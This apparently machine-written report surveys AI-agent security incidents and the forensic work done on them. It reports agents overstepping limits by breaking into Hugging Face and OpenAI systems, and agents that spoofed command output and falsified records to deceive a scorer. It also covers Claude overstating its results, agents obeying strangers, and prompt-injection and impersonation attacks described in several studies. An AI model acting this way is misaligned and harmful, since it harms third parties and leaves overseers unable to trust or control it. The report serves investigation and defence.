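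Hugging Face could not identify the model. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety training or an open-weight model without restrictions. Most of the agents actually ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model with its cyber filters switched off for the test. Both guesses assumed an attacker who wanted to break in. The Diamond Model's first axiom makes the same assumption, which is nearly always safe with malware.

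Two clues pointed to OpenAI. Hugging Face's investigation turned up the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, though neither company has said when anyone noticed it. Wijk and colleagues also found that Hugging Face had turned some agents away as bots on 10 July because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Neither clue would have justified an accusation. OpenAI was a customer, so traffic from its servers was normal, and someone else could have been using its Artifactory server as an intermediary without OpenAI knowing. On 16 July a careful analyst might well have listed OpenAI among the victims.

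It was also hard to infer motive from the logs. Hugging Face, whose summary describes a single agent, inferred that it was trying to steal the solutions to its test. OpenAI describes much the same motive. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and concluded instead that many of the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. These agents mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. An agent that downloads a private dataset leaves the same trace in the victim's logs whether it is looking for solutions or for information about the scorer.

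### Commercial models refused the forensic work

Hugging Face wanted AI to read the logs, because people would have needed days to go through 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the vendors' safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. According to the later summary, GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the material the agents had encrypted.

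Hugging Face has not named the models that refused or published the refusals, and it benefits from this account because its business is hosting open models. But filters also hindered Wijk and colleagues' analysis inside OpenAI until the company gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters, access they call crucial to their work. This is decent confirmation that the obstacle was real, at least for one vendor's model.

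Malware investigators have rarely had to worry that their own tools would refuse to examine it. A victim that wants to use AI to investigate an attack now needs either a vendor willing to lift its filters or a capable open-weight model it can run itself. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to run its own model. One reader of its disclosure asked whether a small organisation without them could do anything useful after such an attack. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on fairly modest equipment, but somebody would still have to set it up before the attack, and small organisations often have nobody to do that.

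### How a request to cancel passwords identified the operator

An alert unrelated to Hugging Face led to the discovery of who ran the agents. On 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and a monitoring tool detected odd requests connected with Artifactory. Staff traced these to ExploitGym and began shutting the tests down. They also found that agents had been keeping files in a storage account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had found the account's password on the internet, where somebody had leaked it.

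Those files included credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two because an intruder had stolen them. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account at Organization 1.

Each of these matches is weaker evidence than it seems. The agents had collected some of their Hugging Face credentials from public leaks, and the password to the storage account was public too, so many different attackers could have been using them, as with Bianco's Chinese domain service. However, three such matches in incidents only days apart are much less likely to be a coincidence. OpenAI could also check the matches against its transcripts, which recorded the agents' commands and reasoning, including the break-in itself. The transcripts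 leave no serious doubt about who the operator was.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the attacker went unidentified for about a week. That fits the seven days between the lockout and the phone call or email that settled who the attacker was. During that week, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had half of the evidence, and neither knew that the other half existed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's disclosure as the victim's view, which OpenAI later completed.

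Hugging Face's public disclosure contained no indicators of compromise, so other companies could not have used it to search their own records. If it had named the storage account, OpenAI might have found a match sooner, provided someone there thought to look. Companies normally withhold such details during an investigation because publishing them also warns the attacker. Some researchers have proposed a private way for a victim to query several vendors at once, which would avoid that problem.

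Once OpenAI knew, it still took time to stop everything. It reports that it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family by 23 July, but that it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Material that agents leave behind can also remain usable after they stop. On 19 July, agents running on a different model came across keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. Locking the agents out on 13 July had protected Hugging Face but could not prevent this reuse of the keys.

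### Counting the agents

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

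OpenAI counted the agents by searching the transcripts of ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for the location of the message board. It found 1,196 transcripts that mentioned it, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. To test how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From the results, they estimate that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts have gaps, so the researchers could read only a bit over 90% of the relevant activity.

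Counting the messages took more work. Agents posted each message as the name of a new folder, starting the name with "zz". OpenAI's copy of that part of Artifactory held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz". The great majority were fragments of files that agents had cut up to share. After the fragments were reassembled, the 1.2 million entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, plus a few thousand more that could not be classified.

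The figure of 700 is less certain, because deciding whether an agent took part in the attack means interpreting what it did. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a short word), so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to other AI agents. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Some of the agents in the count may also have joined the attack only briefly. The figure is best read the way the investigators describe it, as "most of the agents on the board at the time".

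The AI agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the model often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to say explicitly that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but say they can't rule it out. Malware analysts have dealt with forged evidence before, but not with analysis software that might be biased in favour of what it is examining.

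The agents had trouble telling one another apart. On 13 July, one of them accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted reaction. Others then began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, and by the end of that day at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators found the names fairly dependable, since the fuller set of transcripts let them trace almost any message to the agent that had written it.

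### Records that the agents altered

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, many tried to falsify them. Some found a way to interfere with the system that carried out their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. Their automated search missed at least one case they knew of, so the true share is probably higher. Every example they found was a small, obvious trial, but they can't rule out subtler ones, since a successful forgery would be hard to see.

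OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may describe different things, though they look contradictory. The agents fed false output into the system, and the transcript recorded that output accurately. Nobody has shown that an agent rewrote a transcript. Either a rewritten transcript or an accurate record of false output would mislead an investigator who reads only the transcript.

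These forgeries were easier to catch than the one in Olympic Destroyer because an agent had to prepare the trick, and its transcript shows the preparations. The agents also wrote openly in their chains of thought about what they were doing and why. In every case the investigators saw, the reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Malware analysts have never had comparable records of an intruder explaining his deceptions as he carried them out. But these records are stored with whoever runs the model, and Hugging Face had no access to them.

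The message board is a less certain record. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit or delete entries. Wijk and colleagues consider significant tampering unlikely because the attempts they saw had failed and agents had little reason to try. However, they had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

### How far to trust the companies' reports

The reports are credible about who ran the agents. OpenAI's admission that it did is strong evidence because it was against the company's interest, and Hugging Face's separate findings agree with it. The reports are much weaker on what OpenAI's staff knew and what they should have done. The account of the June and July alerts comes from OpenAI alone, and METR's investigators were not asked to check it. They were also not asked to check OpenAI's claim that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than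 a day before the break-in, and a system tuned after an incident will tend to catch that incident anyway.

The outside investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the chosen period as 7–13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some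 of their judgement calls.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires investigators to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, investigators could interview staff and read most of the transcripts, but they could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that American air-crash investigators have. The criticism is fair, though without OpenAI's invitation outsiders would probably know nothing about the 700 agents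 or the altered transcripts.

Companies also choose which incidents to publish. OpenAI's report mentions that in May its agents used leaked credentials to create a repository and a small application on Hugging Face's platform, which it considers unrelated activity. The public learned of this in August. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public while telling investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The complaint mentions Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation among those involved. No court has tested these claims, and the more than 80 incidents were not necessarily all successful break-ins. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

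California's complaint also describes a later escape, on 20 September, that OpenAI allegedly detected within minutes. In that case the company knew at once whose agent it was, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened.

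## What investigators learned from agents used by attackers

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face, but in other cases people have deliberately used agents to attack victims and have tried to stay hidden. How much investigators learned about those people depended largely on which records they happened to obtain.

### Anthropic's account records

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that ran through Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Over the ten days after the detection, staff mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them and notified some of the affected organisations. They counted roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical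 manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

The attackers had built their own software around Claude Code. The software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and handed them to separate instances of Claude. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Most of their hacking tools were standard open-source ones.

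Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. It bases this on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second. That is strong evidence of automation, but the percentage is less precise than it looks because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of work. In one example, Claude works for one to four hours on breaking into a system, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Measured by time, the person's share in this example is roughly 1–14%, whereas Anthropic puts human effort at 10–20% overall. The higher figure may include choosing the targets, which people did.

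Unlike Shambaugh, Anthropic could read the prompts, so it could tell who had picked the targets and when a person had given permission to go further. The same records were unreliable evidence of what had happened on the victims' machines, because Claude often overstated its results. It reported having passwords that did not work and presented public information as a major discovery, so a count of break-ins based on its reports would have been too high.

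Anthropic published no evidence for blaming the Chinese state. It gave no network addresses, file hashes or account details, and did not explain how it linked the accounts to a government. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company has "high confidence" in the attribution. Anthropic may well have good grounds, such as registration or payment data, and may have withheld them to avoid helping the attackers, but nobody outside the company can check. It described in detail how the intruders worked but only asserted who sent them, which is the level of attribution at which Rid and Buchanan expect the least certainty.

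GTG-1002 is also Anthropic's own label, so other analysts can't tell whether they already know the group by another name. Such labels are growing in number, and Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, tags a September 2026 misuse report from Anthropic with 37 of them.

Account records are most useful when the attacker opened the account. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* says that paying for a model leaves a trail, so attackers steal access, use free services or look for unguarded ones. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attackers who took over other people's exposed AI systems and used them to run agents against third parties without the owners' knowledge. An investigator who traced one of those agents to its model would find the system's owner, who is also a victim.

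### Servers that attackers left open

Some of the fullest evidence has come from attackers who exposed their own servers. In one case, an agent that an attacker controlled through the messaging app Telegram responded to a command by starting a file server in the attacker's home directory instead of a separate folder. This let anyone on the internet read the attacker's settings, access keys, target lists and command history, as well as the agent's session logs. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the files and published its analysis on 30 July 2026, according to IT Brew.

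The agent ran on Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, and used the Chinese model DeepSeek. In a session on 7 May 2026, it received one task and chose its own targets. It began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded public attack code and found 84 installations through FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected machines. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent dropped Langflow as not worth the effort. It then compared how widely used ten product families were, searched GitHub for popular new attack code and settled on n8n, a workflow program with 25,209 installations visible in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed an upload form that didn't require a login, and the agent found none.

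Unit 42 recovered no instructions after the first task, and the logs contain the agent's reasons for choosing n8n. This is decent evidence that the agent made the choice itself, but the recovered session breaks off and the attacker had deleted other files. None of the agent's attempts succeeded, but the attacker, working by hand, took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix equipment and ran commands on 11 servers that hosted Marimo, a programming tool.

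Unit 42 came closer to naming a person than Anthropic had. It identifies the attacker by two aliases, "knaithe" and "KnYuan", and describes a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai who claims to be a security researcher. Its main evidence is the person's activity on GitHub, where they maintain a program that collects newly disclosed vulnerabilities, uses DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sends alerts through Telegram. The program's resemblance to the attack is suggestive, but many people use both DeepSeek and Telegram. Unit 42 doesn't give a legal name or a level of confidence, or explain how it settled on Zhuhai. Outsiders can look at the GitHub account, but Unit 42 published only extracts of the server's contents. OpenAI provided some corroboration by telling Unit 42 that it had already disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign.

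The attacker had tried to hide their activity by sending requests to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through another company's proxy, limiting Codex's storage of responses, and emptying folders of attack code after use. However, the agent's file server undid much of this effort.

A similar find followed in July. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko, 2026) analyses 585 files from three public folders on a server in Hong Kong. Hunt.io scans the internet for exposed servers, and Diachenko is a security researcher and journalist. The files included attack code, stolen passwords and scripts written for the ministry's internal systems. The Record notes that the files were public while the intrusion was still going on. The ministry has not confirmed the breach, according to Aviatrix, a security company.

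The folders also held logs from the agent Hermes, running in a "YOLO" mode that skips requests for human approval. There is little evidence for Hunt.io's claim that the agent largely drove the attack. Hunt.io found five logs, in which the agent looks for ways to gain full control of a ministry machine and lists files, including personnel records going back to 2012. The operator had told it to list those files. The logs don't show who wrote or ran most of the other scripts.

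Hunt.io then used certificates to find more of the attacker's servers. A server that offers encrypted connections presents a certificate that names the server and the organisation that issued the certificate. From 29 June, the known server presented certificates that always used the name "www" but listed different issuers, such as "Web Services" and "Cloud Platform". Changing the issuer's name did not change the certificates' JA4X fingerprint, which is a hash of a certificate's structure rather than its contents. A search for that fingerprint together with "www" found two more servers, one in Malaysia and one in Hong Kong.

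Separate evidence supports the link to the second Hong Kong server. The attacker's folders contained a remote-control program called Hades, and Hunt.io analyzed two copies. One communicated with the original server and the other with the second Hong Kong server. The link to Malaysia depends on the certificates alone. A fourth address came from the agent's files. Hermes had saved a snapshot of its settings, which recorded where someone had logged in from. That address is probably the closest of the four to the operator, but it belongs to another Hong Kong provider and may be one more rented machine.

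Hunt.io names no group or person. It has low-to-medium confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese or knows the language well, because of a password containing the Chinese for "thunder god", the Hong Kong hosting and the server's past use to control ShadowPad, a spying program. The ShadowPad clue adds little, since Hunt.io itself considers the server's certificate from that period unrelated to this attack, and rented servers change hands. Unlike Anthropic, though, Hunt.io published addresses, certificates and file hashes that other organisations can search for in their own logs. (The hash it gives for the Windows version of Hades is one character too short, so that one won't match anything.)

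It also showed how to find other copies of Hermes, since anyone who connects to the control panel can see that it belongs to Hermes. A search for the panel returned 5,900 events in a month. Like Bianco's Chinese domain service, the panel cannot single out an attacker. Hermes had more than 140,000 stars on GitHub, and most of the people running it are presumably not attackers.

### Keys and prompts inside malware

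Some malware calls a language model from the victim's machine. It can request new code each time it runs, so defenders may have no fixed malicious code to search for. But the malware still needs a way to reach the model and a prompt to send it. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a 2025 search for both.

Access keys are easy to recognise. OpenAI's, for example, contain an encoded form of the word "OpenAI". SentinelLABS searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 that together contained over 6,000 different keys. Almost all were harmless, and many probably came from careless developers. Searching for prompts worked better, especially when the researchers had a language model score each prompt for malicious intent. Keys may also become less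 useful for finding malware, because some of the free services that Intezer describes don't require them.

The search uncovered MalTerminal, a program that uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code for controlling a machine remotely. It relied on an OpenAI interface retired in November 2023, so it may be the earliest known malware of this kind. But SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack, and thinks the author may have been a professional tester. PromptLock, which the security company ESET announced in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a university research project. Its prompts accurately showed what the program could do, but not whether a criminal or an academic had written it.

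Attackers have used PromptSteal, also known as LameHug, in real operations. Ukraine's computer emergency team linked it to APT28, the Russian group that Kaspersky calls Sofacy. Its samples contain 284 different keys for models hosted by Hugging Face. All of the keys had appeared in a collection of leaked credentials in 2023, so they lead to the people who lost them rather than to the attackers. They can still help analysts connect samples, since few programs would carry the same set. SentinelLABS published hashes for 39 samples of MalTerminal, PromptLock and PromptSteal, so other analysts can obtain the files and check its reading. The keys and prompts don't establish the link to APT28, which is the Ukrainian team's conclusion.

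### Honeypots that look for agents

Researchers can also attract agents with a honeypot, a decoy computer that records what attackers do to it. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) adapted an open-source honeypot that accepts remote logins and put it at ten addresses in various countries. Visitors saw a message telling a language model to enter a certain command before continuing its task. Another message asked for a command containing the name of the first American president. An ordinary attack script would ignore these messages. A person could obey them but would need several seconds to read and type, whereas the GPT-4o agents that Reworr and Volkov built for comparison typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

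Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents in about three months. At least one of the eight was probably a person, who followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. A later count on the project's dashboard, which runs into December 2025, shows 14 possible agents in 16,629,593 interactions. This is about one possible agent per 1.2 million interactions, slightly below the earlier rate. Only three of the 14 also passed the timing test. The 14 may not be separate agents, since the dashboard lists them as attempts from seven addresses, and ten of the attempts came from three of those addresses.

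These counts are probably too low. Developers now train models to ignore instructions planted by strangers, and an agent that ignores the message looks like an ordinary script. A model that reasons at length before each step would also fail the timing test. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their decoys attract indiscriminate attacks and would miss anyone going after better-protected targets. The counts suggest that agents that would follow the planted instructions were rare in mass attacks before 2026, but they provide little evidence about the kind of campaign that Anthropic or Unit 42 described. The decoy records identify only an address and a country.

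A newer design gets more information without relying on gullibility. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that offer something worth stealing, such as a set of access keys, and require the visitor to fill in forms to get it. One form asks which model is connecting. Others ask for a written explanation, which the researchers compare with samples from known models. They measure how well a form separates attackers with

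δ = E[TV(A, B)]

where A and B are the ranges of answers that two different attacking setups give, TV is the total variation distance between them, and E is the average over all pairs of setups. Suppose a form allows only two answers, and one model gives the first answer in 80% of runs and another in 30%. The distance between them is 0.5. It would be 0 if they answered alike and 1 if their answers never overlapped.

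The decoys also test the harness. Some harnesses blank out passwords before the model sees them, so the agent tries to log in with the blanked-out version. The decoys can also leave a request unanswered to see how long the harness waits. In tests with 15 models, the method identified the right model about 90% of the time, and in a separate test with four harnesses it was right in 92% of runs. Six models told to give a false name did so, but their writing still helped to identify them. These are laboratory results from a limited list of candidates. Pasquini and colleagues also cite an attacking agent that recognised open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt explained what to look for, compared with 19% without that explanation. Even a perfect result would identify only the software, which thousands of people may be using.

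### Whether agents hide their operators' habits

Bianco put an attacker's habits at the top of his pyramid because they are the hardest thing for the attacker to change. Agents might make them much easier to change. If attackers let a model choose their methods, the intrusion will reflect the model's habits, which every other attacker using that model shares.

Two campaigns in Latin America offer the best test so far. TrendAI Research's *Vibe Hacking* describes them under the names SHADOW-AETHER-040 and SHADOW-AETHER-064.

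| | SHADOW-AETHER-040 | SHADOW-AETHER-064 |
|---|---|---|
| First seen | Late 2025 | April 2026 |
| Main targets | Governments, including six bodies in Mexico | Financial organisations in Brazil |
| Tools found in both | Chisel, Neo-reGeorg, CrackMapExec, Impacket | The same |
| How the agent reached internal machines | Through a tunnel from a hacked server | The same |
| Model | Claude | Unknown |
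| Evidence of an agent | Its conversations with the attackers, on an exposed server | Reasoning left in the attack scripts |
| Attackers' language | Spanish | Portuguese |

The overlap was close enough that TrendAI Research at first suspected a connection. It now tracks the campaigns separately, mainly because of the language, and says their relationship is unknown. The overlap only partly supports the worry about habits, because human intruders have used the same four tools for years. Without a comparison group of attacks carried out by hand, nobody can tell how much of the overlap came from the agents.

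Record-keeping is a clearer example. SHADOW-AETHER-040's agent kept notes on each victim in Markdown, a simple text format, so it could resume work later. GTG-1002's agent did much the same. Both agents ran on Claude, and an analyst who mistook such notes for the mark of a single group would have linked Spanish-speaking data thieves to a suspected Chinese spying operation.

The evidence that survived came from people's habits in the parts of the work they did themselves. The attacker in Zhuhai had a public project that resembled the attack. Whoever set up the servers in the Thai case kept using the name "www". SHADOW-AETHER-040's operators interrupted their agent whenever it went off course, which left a record of what they wanted. Language is weaker evidence because a model can write in Portuguese for anyone, and an attacker would expect analysts to read the scripts and programs where the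 Portuguese appeared.

Investigators learned more from attackers' mistakes than from their habits. Unit 42 argues that autonomous agents create new risks for the people who use them, because the agent in its case exposed files that would not have existed if a person had done the work. That holds for its case, but an attacker can avoid the same mistake by confining the agent to an empty folder. The successes also come from a skewed sample, as Rid and Buchanan's did. In the Unit 42, Thai ministry and SHADOW-AETHER-040 cases, investigators could read the attackers' private files because the attackers had left a server open. SHADOW-AETHER-064 comes closest to a case without that luck. TrendAI Research had the attackers' scripts and programs but none of their conversations, and it could establish their probable language but not which model they had used.

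## What an agent leaves behind on the machine that runs it

If police seize the machine that runs an agent, or the operator hands it over, investigators can expect to find much more than Unit 42 and Hunt.io found on the attackers' open servers. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes what to look for on a machine that runs OpenClaw, the harness behind MJ Rathbun. Gruber and Hilgert believe theirs is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

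### Comparing the disk before and after each action

Gruber and Hilgert used a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole disk they could copy to a file. They copied the disk before installing OpenClaw, then again after each action they carried out, such as sending the agent a message or adding a calendar event. A program compared each copy with the previous one and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed. The researchers filtered out the operating system's activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed in.

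Examiners have long used this method to learn where ordinary programs keep their data. Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and left out working memory and network traffic. OpenClaw changes quickly, so some details of their results will go out of date.

Nearly all the traces OpenClaw left were in one hidden folder. The most useful files are transcripts of the agent's conversations, which contain the messages it received, the reasoning the model returned, and each tool request and its result. If someone deletes a conversation, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index, so the text stays on the disk.

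A settings file lists the model, the agent's permissions and the messaging services it uses, and backup copies show how these changed over time. The stored credentials include keys for the model, which can lead to an account at the vendor, though that account may be stolen. The agent's memory files are stored next to a personality file like the one MJ Rathbun's operator published. They contain daily notes and a profile of the user, which may include the user's time zone, current projects and preferences. If the operator is unknown, that profile may be the best available description of them.

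OpenClaw stores scheduled jobs in a separate file and logs each run. It also keeps a list of subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task. By default it clears entries within about an hour, but the subagents' transcripts often remain. An examiner can check transcripts against separate technical logs, and a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests tampering. OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up, so restarting the agent can destroy evidence.

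Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces an agent leaves into five "planes". To see whether the scheme works for other software, they applied it to the findings of two earlier studies. One study examined AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, and the other examined the ChatGPT mobile app, which is not an agent.

| Plane | OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | Reasoning in the transcripts | Nothing recovered | Nothing beyond the model's version |
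| Identity and configuration | Settings, personality file, keys | Agent definitions and model settings | Account details, custom instructions |
| Knowledge and recall | Memory files, user profile | Nothing on disk | Stored conversations |
| Communication | Messages, attachments, channel settings | Encrypted network traffic | Messages, voice recordings, uploads |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls, scheduled jobs, subagent records | Nothing recovered | Almost nothing |

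Everything in the two studies fitted one of the categories, but they are so broad that almost any record probably would. The studies also contained almost nothing on reasoning or actions, the two planes that set agents apart from other software, so those planes remain largely untested outside OpenClaw. The scheme is still a useful checklist. Gruber and Hilgert point out that the AutoGen researchers had not treated reasoning or actions as kinds of evidence to look for.

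### Following an action back to a request

In an invented example, an agent at a small firm emails forty customers at 3 a.m. on a Thursday, threatening to sue them over unpaid invoices. The owner says he never asked for that.

The examiner starts with the transcript entry in which the model requested the email program. That entry contains the text of the emails and an identifier. A later entry with the same identifier contains the result, which confirms that the program ran. The model's reasoning just before the request mentions a nightly check of overdue accounts. No user message precedes the request, but the conversation record includes the number of a scheduled job, which the jobs file lists as running every night at 3 a.m.

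The examiner then searches older transcripts for the tool call that created the job, and finds that it was made on Monday, just after a Telegram message. OpenClaw stores Telegram messages with the sender's name, handle and account number, so the examiner can see which account sent it. Gruber and Hilgert propose four classes for an action, and which one applies depends on what the examiner finds at this step.

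| What is behind the scheduled job | Class |
|---|---|
| A message asking the agent to threaten late payers every night | Directly instructed |
| A message asking the agent to keep on top of unpaid invoices | Interpreted from an ambiguous request |
| No request: the agent noticed overdue invoices during a routine check and created the job | Started by the agent |
| Nothing, because Monday's transcript is missing | Indeterminate |

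It is hardest to prove that the agent started something itself, because the proof depends on the absence of a request. The examiner has to rule out that a transcript is missing, and that a person edited the jobs file by hand, which would leave nothing in the transcripts. A subagent's transcript labels its instructions as user messages even though the main agent wrote them, so the examiner has to continue the search in the main agent's transcript. Distinguishing an instruction from an interpretation takes judgement, and Gruber and Hilgert did not test whether two examiners would agree.

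Malware analysts know that such traces are ambiguous. Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) note in *Evasive Intelligence* that a scheduled task may be a program's way of surviving a restart or legitimate automation. Agents create scheduled tasks as part of their normal work, so finding one is even weaker evidence of bad intent than it is in malware analysis.

### Agents that obey strangers

The four classes describe how closely an action follows a request, but not who made the request. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agents of Chaos* that an agent can act on requests from people other than its owner. For two weeks, they ran six OpenClaw agents with email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to make the agents misbehave.

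Two of the agents listed folders, moved files and ran commands for a researcher who was not their owner, as long as the request did not look harmful. When a researcher claimed to be short of time, another agent gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine.

A researcher also deceived the agent by changing their Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where the researcher had already aroused suspicion, the agent noticed that the account number had not changed and refused. In a new private channel, it accepted the researcher as the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and let the researcher reassign administrator access. An examiner could detect the impersonation if the transcript or Discord's records include the account number, but the agent had already deleted some of the files an examiner would want.

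One attack would be particularly hard to reconstruct. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, which was on GitHub, and soon added invented holidays, including one on which the agent was supposed to get other agents to shut down. After a reminder to check the constitution, the agent tried to get them to shut down. An examiner would find a harmless-looking reminder on the agent's disk and a link in its memory. The transcript might preserve the text the agent read, but otherwise the instruction exists only on a page that the attacker can rewrite.

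Requests can also have effects long after anyone made them. A researcher who was not the owner asked two agents to keep replying to each other. The exchange lasted at least nine days, and one agent set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. Someone who examined only the ninth day's records could easily have concluded that the agents had started the exchange themselves.

A request in the transcript is evidence about the account that sent it, and it points to the owner only if few other people could reach the agent. OpenClaw's files help show who could, because they list the accounts allowed to instruct the agent over Telegram. There are far fewer suspects if the agent accepts instructions from only one account than if it responds to email from anyone.

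The agents also refused many requests, including requests to forge an email's sender and to alter stored emails, and one rejected more than 14 variations on a fake administrator command. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that the failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do, so an examiner can't use the study to estimate the odds that a stranger gave a particular order. The study does show that an examiner should not assume the order came from the owner.

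### What the recorded reasoning can prove

The harness can store only as much of a model's reasoning as the vendor sends, which limits what an examiner can learn from it about why the agent acted. Gruber and Hilgert found that the vendors of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send a summary of the reasoning, along with an encrypted version that the examiner can't read. They found the summaries from one Gemini model informative.

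Even the full text of a model's reasoning may omit what influenced its answer. Gruber and Hilgert cite evaluations, some by the vendors, in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. In the invoice example, the owner's message may have prompted the threats even if the reasoning never mentions it.

The reasoning is better evidence of what the agent had read. If it mentions an invoice number that appears in only one customer's email, the agent had almost certainly seen that email before it acted. This doesn't prove that the email caused the threat, but it gives the examiner something to check. The reasoning also doesn't show what the owner knew. With some models, OpenClaw passes on only the final answer, so a transcript can contain plans the owner never saw.

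The agent's own reports need checking too. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent reported that it had deleted a confidential email, but its owner then found the email still in the mailbox.

### Why running the agent again does not settle it

A malware analyst who is unsure what a program did can run the same file again in a sandbox, an isolated machine. This sometimes fails because malware has for decades checked whether it is in a sandbox and behaved harmlessly if so, as Aonzo and colleagues describe. But the check is in the file, so the analyst can look for it and disguise the sandbox.

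No single file reliably shows what an agent did. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions and held everything they could constant, the traces still differed. A request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes a new line in the checklist that the agent reads whenever a timer starts it. Gruber and Hilgert attribute the differences to three causes: the model's output is partly random, the harness assembles the model's input from memory files and other material that keeps changing, and outside services may respond differently each time. Folder layouts, settings and credentials were the same from run to run, so an examiner can rely on finding them in the usual places.

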